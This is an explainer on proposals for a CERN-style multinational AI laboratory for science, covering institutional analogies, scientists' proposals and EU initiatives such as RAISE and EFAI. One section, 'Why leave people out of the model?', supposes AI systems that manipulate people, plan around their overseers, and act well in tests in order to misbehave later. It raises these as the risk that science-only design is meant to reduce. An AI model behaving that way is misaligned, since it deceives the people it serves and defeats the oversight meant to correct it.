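# Proposals for a CERN-style multinational laboratory for scientific AI

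## What does "a CERN for AI" mean?

"A CERN for AI" is the usual name for a proposed artificial intelligence laboratory that several governments would create, own and pay for together. The model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first suggested the idea publicly in 2017, at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. Scientists, think tanks and politicians have since taken it up, but they have different laboratories in mind, and some mean something other than a laboratory.

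### CERN, EMBL and ITER

European governments founded CERN in 1954 after Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied them for a joint physics laboratory, according to the London think tank Chatham House. CERN builds and runs particle accelerators. Its *The Large Hadron Collider* describes the largest as a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets in a tunnel 100 metres underground. CERN's *Bring nations together* lists 25 member states and 11 associates.

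The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) dates from 1974 and has its headquarters in Heidelberg. More than 30 countries support it. It does its own research, but its most widely used product is a service, the biological databases that its institute near Cambridge builds and hosts. EMBL's *Missions* reports that several million people consult them each year.

ITER is a single machine under construction in southern France. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that hydrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States share the cost, mostly by delivering finished parts. ITER's *In a Few Lines* gives 2034 as the start of research.

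CERN, ITER and EMBL are all intergovernmental organisations, which states set up by agreement and which have their own legal personality and a council of members. States also have an economic reason to share them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that CERN and ITER have high fixed costs, beyond the budget of any university and of some countries. CERN's collider ring, for example, has to be paid for in full before it can produce any collisions. EMBL fits this description more loosely. Many countries could afford a biological database, but it would be wasteful for thirty of them to build the same one.

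The AI counterpart of the accelerator is compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. People often measure it in GPU hours, each equal to one AI chip running for one hour. Models learn from data during training, which for a large model takes thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre. The largest training runs produce general-purpose models, which learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task, including interacting with people. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

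Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could sensibly share the cost of building and running a large computing cluster, because compute is so expensive and frontier models need so much of it. The analogy with CERN holds on cost but is weaker on private competition. CERN gave physicists an instrument they could not have had otherwise, and no company ever built a rival to the Large Hadron Collider, whereas a few AI companies already own a disproportionate share of the world's AI compute. The founders of a joint AI laboratory would have to decide whether to compete with those companies, check on them, or do the work they neglect.

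### Different laboratories under one name

Sastry and colleagues sort the possibilities by technical objective and arrive at four.

The plainest meaning is a shared provider of compute, open to any large AI research project. This is the closest to what CERN does. CERN's *Our Mission* lists among the laboratory's tasks providing accelerators to researchers, who bring their own questions. A compute provider would likewise leave the choice of research mostly to its users, and its hardest regular decision would be how to divide computing time among them.

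A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models itself, aiming to do so safely and for broadly shared benefit. It resembles ITER more than CERN, since everyone would be working on one very expensive object. Its supporters can have opposite goals. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, defines a CERN for AI as a project that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility, alongside an international agency that monitors everyone's compute. This plan is an attempt to end the race to build frontier AI. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* is about helping Europe compete in that race. The Brussels think tank wants a laboratory that can keep up with the leading private companies, and estimates that it would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

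The next type is a laboratory for public goods, which Sastry and colleagues call a "CERN for AI for Good". Public goods are widely useful things that companies have little reason to supply because they cannot easily charge for them. The paper's examples are AI for clean energy, medical research and the UN's development goals. The laboratory's output might resemble EMBL's databases. Most proposals for a laboratory devoted to scientific AI are of this type.

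The last is a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how AI systems behave and how to control them. Chatham House examines this version at length. Such a laboratory might build no leading models of its own. It could produce robustness tests, auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias. Unlike CERN, it would depend on companies for access to what it studies, because they hold the frontier models and training data and have reasons to keep both private.

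The phrase has an even broader meaning in European politics. Two European Union schemes have been described as "akin to a CERN for AI". The AI Gigafactories scheme would put supercomputers in several European countries, while AI for Science consists mostly of calls for research grant applications. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, argues that neither scheme looks much like CERN. A spokeswoman for the Commission, the EU's executive, told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and implied no role for Switzerland, where CERN is based. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens ask for a single research centre with long-term public funding and warn against letting others dilute or repackage the concept.

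### What the name leaves open

Choosing one of the four objectives still leaves other decisions open, which Miles Brundage lists in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Brundage, an AI policy researcher and a primary author of the paper by Sastry and colleagues, favours a CERN for AI. He offers several definitions of it in the same essay before conceding that "the devil is in the details".

Brundage leaves open what the project is for, how many countries join and which ones, and what they and any participating companies get in return. The laboratory could be a government agency or a non-profit organisation that governments fund, and either would need a way to make large and small decisions. The founders could start from nothing or build on private companies, and the laboratory could absorb AI development that now happens elsewhere or operate alongside it. He also leaves open the order of the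 steps and who may sell what the laboratory invents.

How well the CERN analogy fits depends most on the choices about companies. CERN is a physics laboratory whose members are states, with a council of governments. Brundage prefers something very different, a coalition of countries and companies that would eventually become the leading developer of advanced AI. He is unsure whether to keep using the term. The alternatives he mentions include the International Space Station, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Manhattan Project, and each has unwanted associations of its own.

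GCSP also raises the question of whether a CERN for AI would be one central facility, a distributed network, or only a joint fund. A joint fund would need no building and hardly any staff, so the name "CERN" would fit it only loosely.

Because the term is used so loosely, an argument against one version can be mistaken for an argument against all of them. The LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic version is a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. It adds that the versions that would help, such as a pause in development combined with a merger of the leading companies' efforts, look unrealistic. It argues instead for binding limits on AI and an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a serious objection to a frontier laboratory whose purpose is safety. It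 has much less force against a laboratory that builds models of proteins or plasmas, which could be worth funding without catching up with the leading companies.

### Scientific AI and the two senses of "science-only"

Scientific AI means AI systems built or used for research in the natural sciences and engineering, such as analysing measurements, speeding up simulations, predicting how a molecule folds, or proposing the next experiment. The term excludes psychology and economics here because AI systems for those sciences would need knowledge about people, which some advocates of a restricted laboratory want to keep out.

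A laboratory's promise to stick to science could mean two things. An AI system is science-only by design if its builders made it without abilities outside science and engineering. It is science-only by use if it is a general-purpose model but rules and access controls restrict it to scientific work.

Particle physics has a clear example of the first. *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (2026) presents EveNet, a model pretrained on 500 million simulated collisions. Each collision produces a varying number of particles, and EveNet converts that set into a common internal description that physicists can use for many different analyses. Part of the training is self-supervised, which means that the right answers come from the data themselves, as when a model has to fill in a hidden piece. Physicists have usually designed and trained a new model for every analysis. *Foundation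 models for high-energy physics* (2025) explains that pretraining takes a lot of computing, but adapting the pretrained model to a new task takes less than starting again from scratch. EveNet is therefore general within its field, but it is far from a general-purpose model, since its input is a set of particles and nobody can ask it a question in English.

CERN may soon be involved in something similar. In October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with the French AI company Mistral to build a "Large Physics Model". Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) describes a model trained on billions of simulated collisions, which would replace the specialised algorithms that now reconstruct and identify particles. The partners have given no budget or timetable. The model will be science-only by design if it is trained only on simulated collisions, but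 not if the engineers start from one of Mistral's language models and add the physics afterwards.

An example of the second sense is an ordinary chatbot that only accredited researchers can log in to. The terms of use allow only scientific work, and staff check the logs. Sastry and colleagues discuss a related arrangement, structured access, in which users send requests to a model over a network and never hold a copy of it. The rules limit how researchers use the chatbot but don't change its abilities, so it can still write personal letters or fraudulent emails. The restriction also depends on the laboratory keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the chatbot without following the rules.

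### Why leave people out of the model?

Some AI safety researchers prefer restriction by design because they want powerful AI systems to have no model of people or of themselves, where "model" means internal knowledge good enough to make predictions with. To manipulate a person, a system must predict what she wants, what she will believe after reading a given sentence, and what she will not bother to check. A system that has learned only how particles scatter has nothing to base such predictions on. Similarly, to plan around its overseers, a system would have to represent in some form that it is a program, that people are watching what it does, and that they may retrain it or switch it off if they dislike what they see. Without that knowledge it could still fail badly, but it would be much less likely to behave well in tests in order to misbehave later. The idea appeals to these researchers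 because it does not depend on giving the system good aims and verifying them, which is hard to do.

The protection is strongest when the training data are particle collisions, protein structures or weather records. It is weaker when the data include scientific papers, because people write papers to persuade other people, and a fair number of recent papers are about AI. Restricting how a model is used provides no such protection, because it does not reduce what the model has learned about its users.

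People can still misuse a system that knows nothing about people. Much of science is dual use, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones, and a model that understands only proteins might still help someone design a toxin. Sastry and colleagues name specialised military AI as a possible major risk that needs little compute, which makes it hard to control by restricting chips.

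How much of this a joint laboratory could adopt depends on what kind of laboratory it is. One that builds frontier models could at most restrict them to scientific use, because a frontier model is general-purpose by definition. A safety laboratory has to study models that understand people, since those are the models that might manipulate people. A shared compute provider could refuse to host training on data about people, but its staff would then have to inspect what users run, and Sastry and colleagues warn that such monitoring can expose private and commercially sensitive information. A public-goods laboratory has the most freedom, at least while it works on problems like fusion or protein structure, where a model of people would be of little help.

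## Which scientists have called for one, and why?

Scientists have been asking for a joint AI laboratory for almost ten years, but their reasons have changed. In 2017 and 2018 they argued that universities were too small for the most important AI research and that companies were hiring away the people who could do it. By 2026 companies had AI systems that solved famous open problems, and advocates of a laboratory complained that most scientists could not use the best ones. Hardly any of these advocates asked for an AI system that knows nothing about people.

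### Talent and scale

After suggesting the idea at the Geneva summit, Gary Marcus explained his reasons in a New York Times essay in July 2017. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read. He argued that a machine would have to parse sentences, connect their content with other knowledge, and work out what the writer implied, and that each of these tasks would take a single university laboratory a lifetime. Companies had enough money for the whole job, but he expected them to concentrate on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He envied physicists for CERN, which had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, pursued well-defined projects and shared its results with the world. He did not say how much an AI equivalent should cost.

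Much of Marcus's argument is now out of date. He said, for example, that AI could not read a story and summarise what it means, which any chatbot now does. Companies built those chatbots with deep learning, which he thought insufficient on its own. One of those companies was OpenAI, which he had called tiny because it had about 50 staff. His call for AI to be a public good and not "the property of a privileged few" has lasted better, and most later proposals include some version of it.

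The next call came from machine learning researchers who were worried about losing their colleagues. Their open letter of 24 April 2018, ELLIS (2018), proposed a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, an intergovernmental organisation like EMBL with laboratories at the top academic sites in its partner countries. US companies were constantly trying to recruit almost all the best researchers at Europe's leading sites, and the signatories thought such people were much scarcer than research money. The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) compared the proposal to CERN, which governments created partly to stop physicists leaving for the United States.

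The ELLIS letter estimates that each laboratory would need around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget that would rise to €30 million during the first ten years. Ten laboratories of this size would therefore cost about €1 billion to equip and eventually €300 million a year to run. Each host country would pay for its own laboratory, while the EU, foundations and companies would help pay for fellowships.

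To keep national politics out of hiring, the signatories also proposed that a committee of researchers from outside the host country choose each laboratory's researchers. Academic excellence would be the only criterion for choosing sites, so countries without an outstanding site would have had little reason to join.

ELLIS began more modestly, as a professional association. *Top European Machine Learning Scientists Join Forces to Establish European Excellence Network* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2018) announced it in December 2018, with plans for a research network and a Europe-wide PhD programme. The founders considered several routes, including an intergovernmental working group. ELLIS expected that some regions might move faster than national governments, and the German state of Baden-Württemberg had already reserved money for an institute.

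A second group of AI researchers thought ELLIS was too narrow because it concentrated on machine learning. In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek called in 2018 for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE, since renamed CAIRNE). They wanted it to cover every branch of AI and described it as a distributed "CERN for AI". Existing laboratories would form a network around a new hub with a large data centre, robotics laboratories and test facilities. Researchers would visit the hub for limited periods to work together, and it would have no permanent scientific staff. The three deliberately left the financing open. The two groups agreed to endorse each other's proposals.

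CLAIRE's founders preferred a network because they thought AI depended less on a single experimental facility than particle physics did. That view was reasonable in 2018 but became harder to defend once the leading models needed thousands of chips in one place, so CLAIRE asked for more. CLAIRE and euRobotics' *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the public funding for a CERN for AI at roughly €100 billion between 2024 and 2029, or about twelve times CERN's budget each year. The main aim had shifted from science to giving Europeans trustworthy alternatives to foreign systems such as ChatGPT by the end of the decade. Hoos and Irgens now want a single research centre, which CESAER says would be established by treaty.

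*Securing Our Digital Future*, a 2023 petition on openPetition, asks the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for a public supercomputing facility with 100,000 AI chips to train open-source models. It collected 3,627 signatures.

The main American proposal has a more diplomatic purpose. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022), a white paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), proposes a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) in which "like-minded countries" would do research together so that they could draw on one another's resources and strengths. The restriction to like-minded countries would rule out a membership as mixed as ITER's.

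### AI as a tool for other sciences

ELLIS, CLAIRE and MAIRI were plans to improve AI research. Chemists or astronomers might benefit eventually, but would not be the main users. In 2024 Europe's academies, which advise the European Commission through a consortium called SAPEA, supported a proposal meant mainly for such scientists. The European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS) would give academic researchers computing power, good data and expert help with AI.

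A year later, four existing joint laboratories, CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL, replied to a European Commission consultation with *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025). ESO runs astronomical observatories, and ILL runs a neutron source that researchers use to study materials. The four laboratories want a European AI Research Council to set the direction, and a small number of centres of excellence to carry out the research programme and provide services and training. EU-backed computing centres would supply the compute, with a share reserved for science. Before building anything, the programme would also assess whether AI is the best approach to a given scientific question, a step that no other proposal mentions.

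CERN and its partners responded to the call for a "CERN for AI" by suggesting that existing organisations could host some of the centres, rather than by asking for another CERN. They use the phrase to describe the way European research organisations already work together. They have an obvious interest in this proposal, since they would be the hosts, but it also has practical advantages. A centre inside EMBL would start with biologists, biological data and a legal status that a new organisation might need years to acquire.

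A council and several centres would find it hard to concentrate enough compute and staff on one very large model, so the plan suits a programme of many specialised tools. The four organisations give no budget, so it is hard to tell how many tools they have in mind.

### Parisi and public control

In late August 2026, Italian media reported that a Nobel laureate wanted a European CERN for AI. Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa* (2026), a summary of a Bergamo newspaper article, identifies him as Giorgio Parisi, a physicist known for his work on complex systems, and notes that the proposal included no timetable or financial details.

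*A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) came out of a round table that Parisi and the mathematical physicist Pierluigi Contucci organised in Bologna on 9 October 2025. It proposes a non-profit research centre with a small permanent staff, many visitors and a physical hub. The centre would combine computers that Europe already has with a growing stock of its own. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who disagree publicly about how dangerous AI is. The manifesto lists twelve principles but does not specify a sum of money.

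At a meeting of the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy, Parisi said that AI research had moved dramatically from public institutions to companies, and that this had reduced democratic oversight of information. The academy wants a public centre with open data and code. In June 2026, Parisi told Elly Schlein, who leads the opposition Democratic Party, that a European centre was a democratic necessity, according to La Repubblica's *Il Nobel Parisi dialoga con Schlein*.

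The centre would mostly study AI itself. Contucci and colleagues want a theory of how AI works, which they compare to thermodynamics and the steam engine. The comparison is a good one, because Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics in 1824 by thinking about engines that other people had been building for a century. Researchers may likewise be able to understand large models without owning the largest one. In the manifesto, Contucci and colleagues also hope that small and medium-sized teams can get competitive results from efficient models. If so, the centre could be fairly cheap. If the best results continue to require the most compute, the centre could still explain AI, but it would have less to offer a biologist who wants the strongest available system.

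The petition has two versions. The Italian one, Unibo Magazine's *Verso un Centro Europeo di Ricerca sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*, gives open-source development unconditional priority, so a laboratory that followed it would have no stated reason to keep a dangerous model private. The English one, which Bengio, Hinton and the AI safety researcher Stuart Russell signed, gives open-source development priority only "when it does not endanger the public", and adds research on designing AI that will not harm people.

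The proposal has had more political success than its predecessors, at least in Italy. The research minister, Anna Maria Bernini, gave it her full support at the academy's meeting, which Accademia dei Lincei's *Un centro europeo per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) dates to 26 February 2026. In September the University of Perugia held an international conference at Gubbio that discussed the proposal among other ideas, as Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported. However, a minister's support does not guarantee funding, and the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore pointed out that none of the earlier attempts at an "AI CERN" had CERN's institutional and political weight.

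### A public frontier system for researchers

Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician at the University of Montreal, makes the most direct case for a laboratory that serves scientists. His essay appeared on 17 September 2026 on the blog of Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always stay smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. How OpenAI obtained and released the result caused controversy among mathematicians.

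Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, calls this a wake-up call and gives four objections to leaving frontier AI with a few companies. The simplest is that some research uses sensitive, proprietary or classified information, and the people responsible for that information need it to be well protected and need somebody to hold accountable if it leaks.

Unpublished ideas are sensitive too. A mathematician who asks a chatbot for help with an unfinished proof gives her work to the company that runs it. She needs a guarantee that the material will not reach a system that might reproduce it or finish the proof. Koukoulopoulos argues that the mere possibility of such reuse damages trust, so he does not need to show that it has ever happened. He cites the disputes over Navier–Stokes and over a recent result on non-sofic groups, a type of algebraic object.

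Koukoulopoulos also objects to companies' incentives. Competition encourages them to produce spectacular results quickly, but science also needs careful checking, proper credit and clear explanation. A theorem is most useful to mathematicians once they have understood the ideas in its proof. As an example of the damage, he cites Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years on the gaps between prime numbers and produced the first improvement in the record for more than a decade. AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days. He fears that large organisations will routinely overtake years of work by young researchers, though he does not want anyone to withhold stronger results.

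The remaining objection is that access is unequal. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than its best public one, and several other recent advances in mathematics came from unreleased models. Researchers whom AI companies employ or choose as partners can use tools that nobody else can buy.

Koukoulopoulos proposes a publicly funded frontier AI system for academic research. Every researcher would have free basic access through a chat window and agents that carry out tasks on their own. Projects that needed large amounts of compute or teams of agents would apply for them, which is how physicists and astronomers already share scarce machines. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 also calls for public alternatives to companies' AI.

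He suggests that Canada and the EU could start. When he wrote, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had just proposed that Canada become the EU's first "associate member", and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was in Strasbourg to address the European Parliament. Canada had also committed C$2 billion over five years to compute, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, and the EU was offering up to €10 billion towards as many as seven very large AI computing centres.

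The current political climate may help, but the laboratory does not depend on it, because a country can join an intergovernmental organisation without any special relationship with the EU. Britain and Switzerland, for example, both belong to CERN. Funding is a greater difficulty. Governments have promised the money for computing centres that serve several kinds of user, including companies, and someone would have to persuade them to reserve a large part of it for academic science.

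### Which objections need a new laboratory?

Of the four objections, only unequal access is clearly a reason to create an organisation that trains its own models. It would be cheaper for governments to sign contracts with AI companies on behalf of their researchers, or to buy computers and run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Researchers with confidential data mostly need a computer that their institution trusts. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines or on a public supercomputer, so its records never reach the model's developer. For less sensitive data, a contract with audits and penalties would probably be enough. A joint laboratory might be a poor place for classified data, because governments are usually reluctant to let other governments' employees see their secrets.

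Contracts protect unpublished ideas less well. A company can promise not to store prompts or train on them, and many already promise this to business customers. But if the company's next model finds the proof a mathematician was working on, she cannot tell whether it learned from her drafts or found the proof independently, as a strong model might well do. Auditors could inspect the company's records, but they would need far more access than companies normally give. Public compute is a simpler solution because the company never sees the drafts. The public operator would still need strict rules, since some of its own staff might be working on the same theorem.

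Neither a contract nor a public laboratory would give companies the incentives of a university. Koukoulopoulos accepts that public AI cannot stop companies from pursuing scientific results. If every mathematician had had free access to a frontier system, Stadlmann would probably have lost her record just as quickly, because more people could have beaten it, but she would have worked with the same tools as her competitors. A public laboratory could also pay people to check and explain what AI systems find, which companies have less reason to do. That is a good use of public money, but research councils could fund it through ordinary grants.

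Unequal access is the hardest problem to solve without a new laboratory. Extra computers don't help a scientist who needs a model that a company keeps secret. Governments could try to negotiate access to unreleased models and have an independent committee choose the projects, which would at least stop companies from picking which scientists benefit. But a company may withhold a model to keep an advantage or because it considers the model unsafe to release, and it could refuse in either case.

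The EU has begun to test what companies will agree to. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Mistral, Nvidia and four other organisations have pledged support for researchers under RAISE, the EU's programme of AI resources for science. This support can include advanced models and computing capacity. The pledges may help with the cost of AI, but they are voluntary. OpenAI, whose unreleased model prompted Koukoulopoulos's essay, is not among the first contributors.

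Governments would have a stronger position if they negotiated together. *Ricerca e democrazia nell'epoca delle Big Tech* (2026), a report by the Italian scientists' group Gruppo 2003, recommends joint bargaining with the large suppliers now and an institution on the scale of CERN in the longer run. That order seems sensible because contracts and public compute could deal with most of the concerns about data and ideas within a few years. A laboratory of their own would give governments an alternative if a supplier raised its prices or withdrew. But to end the inequality that Koukoulopoulos describes, the laboratory's model would have to be about as good as the ones companies keep to themselves.

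### Restricted by use, if at all

The proposals that limit a laboratory to science do so mainly by restricting who can use its AI. Koukoulopoulos wants a frontier system that researchers can talk to, which means a general-purpose model with access limited to academics. EDIRAS would choose its users in a similar way, and the limit to science in its name does not cover what its AI may learn.

Other proposals are not limited in either sense. Marcus wanted a machine that understands stories, which are mostly about people. The founders of ELLIS saw machine learning as the best chance of approaching human-level general intelligence. Hoos and colleagues wanted AI researchers to work with social scientists, and Contucci and colleagues list language technology and self-improving systems among their centre's subjects. The think tanks that have worked out the organisation in more detail, including Chatham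 House, the Centre for Future Generations and Canada's CIGI, also propose broader laboratories.

CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL come closest to proposing AI that is restricted by design, because they want applications tailored to each scientific field. These could include a model trained only on telescope images. But they want specialised tools because they suit the work, and they do not propose excluding knowledge about people.

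This is understandable, since most of these scientists worry about who controls AI, and a system without knowledge of people would not solve that problem. Such a system could also make some of their other wishes harder to meet. A system trained only on formal mathematics might prove a theorem without knowing that people exist, but Koukoulopoulos also wants proofs that mathematicians can understand. To explain a proof well, a system needs some idea of what its reader already knows.

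## What have European governments set up so far?

By December 2026 no group of governments had signed a treaty to create a joint AI laboratory. European governments had made looser arrangements: subsidies for very large computing centres, a grant programme for scientists who use AI, and the beginnings of a non-profit laboratory that seven countries launched on 2 December. The European Commission has compared both the computing centres and the grants to CERN. The new laboratory is more like CERN than either, but companies have promised most of its money.

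### From a promise to gigafactories

Ursula von der Leyen first promised a European AI Research Council in July 2024, when she was seeking a second term as President of the Commission. Europe would use the council to pool its resources in a similar way to CERN, but her programme gave no budget or legal form for it. CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL took up the idea in their joint proposal the following year.

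At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen presented InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion of public and private money for AI. It included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission compared this partnership with industry to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens report that von der Leyen told the summit she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", although Gary Marcus had suggested it more than seven years earlier.

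Gigafactories, like CERN's accelerators, are expensive enough to be worth sharing. But CERN's member states own the accelerators and decide together what to build next, whereas the gigafactory money is largely a subsidy for companies. In July 2026, almost a year and a half after the Paris announcement, the EU invited bids for seven gigafactories (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The companies competing for the nearly €10 billion of public funding include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns Lidl (Rhein-Zeitung, *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories*, 2026). The winners will presumably need paying customers to recover their own investment, so scientists will be one group of users among several.

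The EU and participating countries already buy and run shared supercomputers for European scientists through EuroHPC. Canada joined in October 2026, a month after Koukoulopoulos suggested that Canada and the EU start a public AI system for researchers. Several other non-EU countries, including Norway and Britain, already belonged. As at CERN, researchers bring their own projects, but EuroHPC has no scientific staff who could train a large model for everyone to use. Canada's entry makes it easier to share computers across the Atlantic, but someone would still have to create the research organisation that Koukoulopoulos wants.

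### RAISE

The Commission's main response to the 2024 promise is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, according to Science|Business (2025). Two commissioners launched it as a pilot on 3 November 2025 at a summit in Copenhagen. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) calls it a virtual institute. It has no building and links existing research groups, data and computers. The Commission hopes it will help improve cancer treatments and predictions of earthquake damage, among other things.

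The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, about 0.1% of its €93.5 billion budget. Most of the money goes out through ordinary calls, in which groups of researchers compete for grants. Science|Business lists €30 million for foundation models in fields such as materials science and climate change, €32 million for laboratory automation and €30 million for a doctoral network. It also lists €28 million for thematic "networks of excellence" in materials science, agriculture and environmental science, and €3 million for a secretariat. These sums total €123 million, so the official figure must exclude some of this money.

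Horizon Europe also contributes €600 million to the gigafactories, more than five times the pilot's own budget. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* describes this as paying for dedicated access for science, while Science|Business describes it as research money diverted to the gigafactories. Both descriptions can be true, but scientists need to know whether the €600 million buys them a guaranteed share of machine time or only helps a company build the centre.

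People at the Copenhagen summit welcomed the planned grants, but some worried that RAISE was too small and had no clear strategy. Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist who co-writes an annual report on the AI industry, attended three sessions on RAISE and told Science|Business that he still had no idea what it was in concrete terms. He thinks EU investments in AI are always 10 to 100 times too small. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure". He agreed that Europe needed more coordination, but said that some fields mostly lack data while others lack computing power or people. Associations of research universities were more positive, though they too wanted more money.

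Critics also complained about speed. Most of the calls belong to Horizon Europe's programme for 2026 and 2027, and Science|Business warned that the projects might not start until 2028 or 2029, which is a long wait in AI. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at EMBL, added that Horizon Europe projects are hard to change once they have begun. Researchers were still carrying out plans they had written before ChatGPT existed. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, accepted the criticism and wants to let scientists change course mid-project.

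In October 2026 RAISE opened three websites: the RAISE Hub, a forum and an observatory. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes the hub as a single place to look for people, data, computing power and expertise. The Commission also began to collect pledges of support from companies and foundations. The Brussels Times reports that donors must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and that the Commission will review the scheme every year. Most donors will probably give software licences, cloud services or other help in kind instead of money. These would help a biologist who needs a particular tool, but RAISE can't use licences or cloud services to pay engineers.

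The European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI) is the part of RAISE that most resembles an institute. In November 2026 it won the Commission's competition to pilot the virtual institute, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). The University of Copenhagen leads it, with 33 partner institutions and 21 supporting ones in 17 countries. They include eight of the top ten European centres for AI research in one ranking of computer science departments, among them Oxford, Cambridge and the Swiss federal institutes in Zurich and Lausanne. ELAI will study AI itself, including its efficiency and safety. It plans to start on 1 January 2027, sooner than the critics in Copenhagen had feared.

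ELAI grew partly out of ELLIS, whose founders wanted an annual budget of up to €30 million for each of their laboratories. ELAI has €17 million for five years, or €3.4 million a year for the whole consortium. If its 33 partners shared the money equally, each would get about €100,000 a year, roughly enough for one or two researchers. The grant will not pay for training a large model, but the partners have far larger budgets of their own, and it could help them coordinate work they already do.

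Scientists have an advisory role in RAISE, and in 2026 the Commission issued a call for an academic advisory board, but the Commission still decides which calls to fund. Any larger programme will have to wait for the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe in that budget, but member states and the European Parliament have to agree on the final figure. The Commission wants to expand RAISE and add a "moonshot", an ambitious large project, on the next generation of AI. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, told the Copenhagen summit that the project would look beyond large language models to physics-based or science-based AI. He presented this as a way to prepare for the next generation of AI instead of trying to catch up in the current one.

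### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI, which European leaders launched at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris, has a similar scientific aim but is organised very differently. Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, they want an open, non-profit laboratory for research beyond large language models. It would take on projects that are too slow for venture capital and need more computing power and engineering than a university has.

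That gap is real in Europe, though less obvious elsewhere. The largest American AI companies can afford long-term research as well as products, and Europe has few companies of that size. EFAI's founders also hope to keep talented researchers in Europe and encourage new start-ups. These aims are only partly compatible, because if EFAI publishes its results, companies in California and Shenzhen can use them as easily as companies in Munich. Europe's advantage would then have to come mostly from the people who did the work and stayed nearby. EFAI's subject is AI in general, and these aims don't limit it to the natural sciences.

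EFAI starts with more than €1 billion, about ten times the budget of the RAISE pilot. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have committed €800 million of this over five years. The governments' contribution is mainly in kind. They plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. The companies' promise is the firmer one for now, since the Élysée release calls it a "commitment" but says the countries are "planning to support" the laboratory with computing time.

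The founders have chosen to organise EFAI as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form that lets several member states run a digital project together. An EDIC has its own legal personality and an assembly of members. The Commission can create one by a decision once at least three member states have applied, so the founders don't have to negotiate a treaty and get their parliaments to ratify it. The Commission has promised to fast-track the approvals, but in early December the EDIC did not yet exist.

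EU law requires that member states together hold a majority of the votes in an EDIC's assembly, however much its other members pay. Companies could therefore supply most of EFAI's cash without being able to outvote the governments. They might still have considerable informal influence, since a director will be reluctant to annoy the donors who provide up to four-fifths of the initial budget. The Commission takes part without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities that a centrally managed EU programme helps to fund. The consortium's statutes will have to set out how votes are divided among the seven countries and who chooses the research.

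EFAI already has an advisory committee. One member is Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). IDEAS is also a partner in ELAI, a separate project with a similar name, so the two projects have some people in common.

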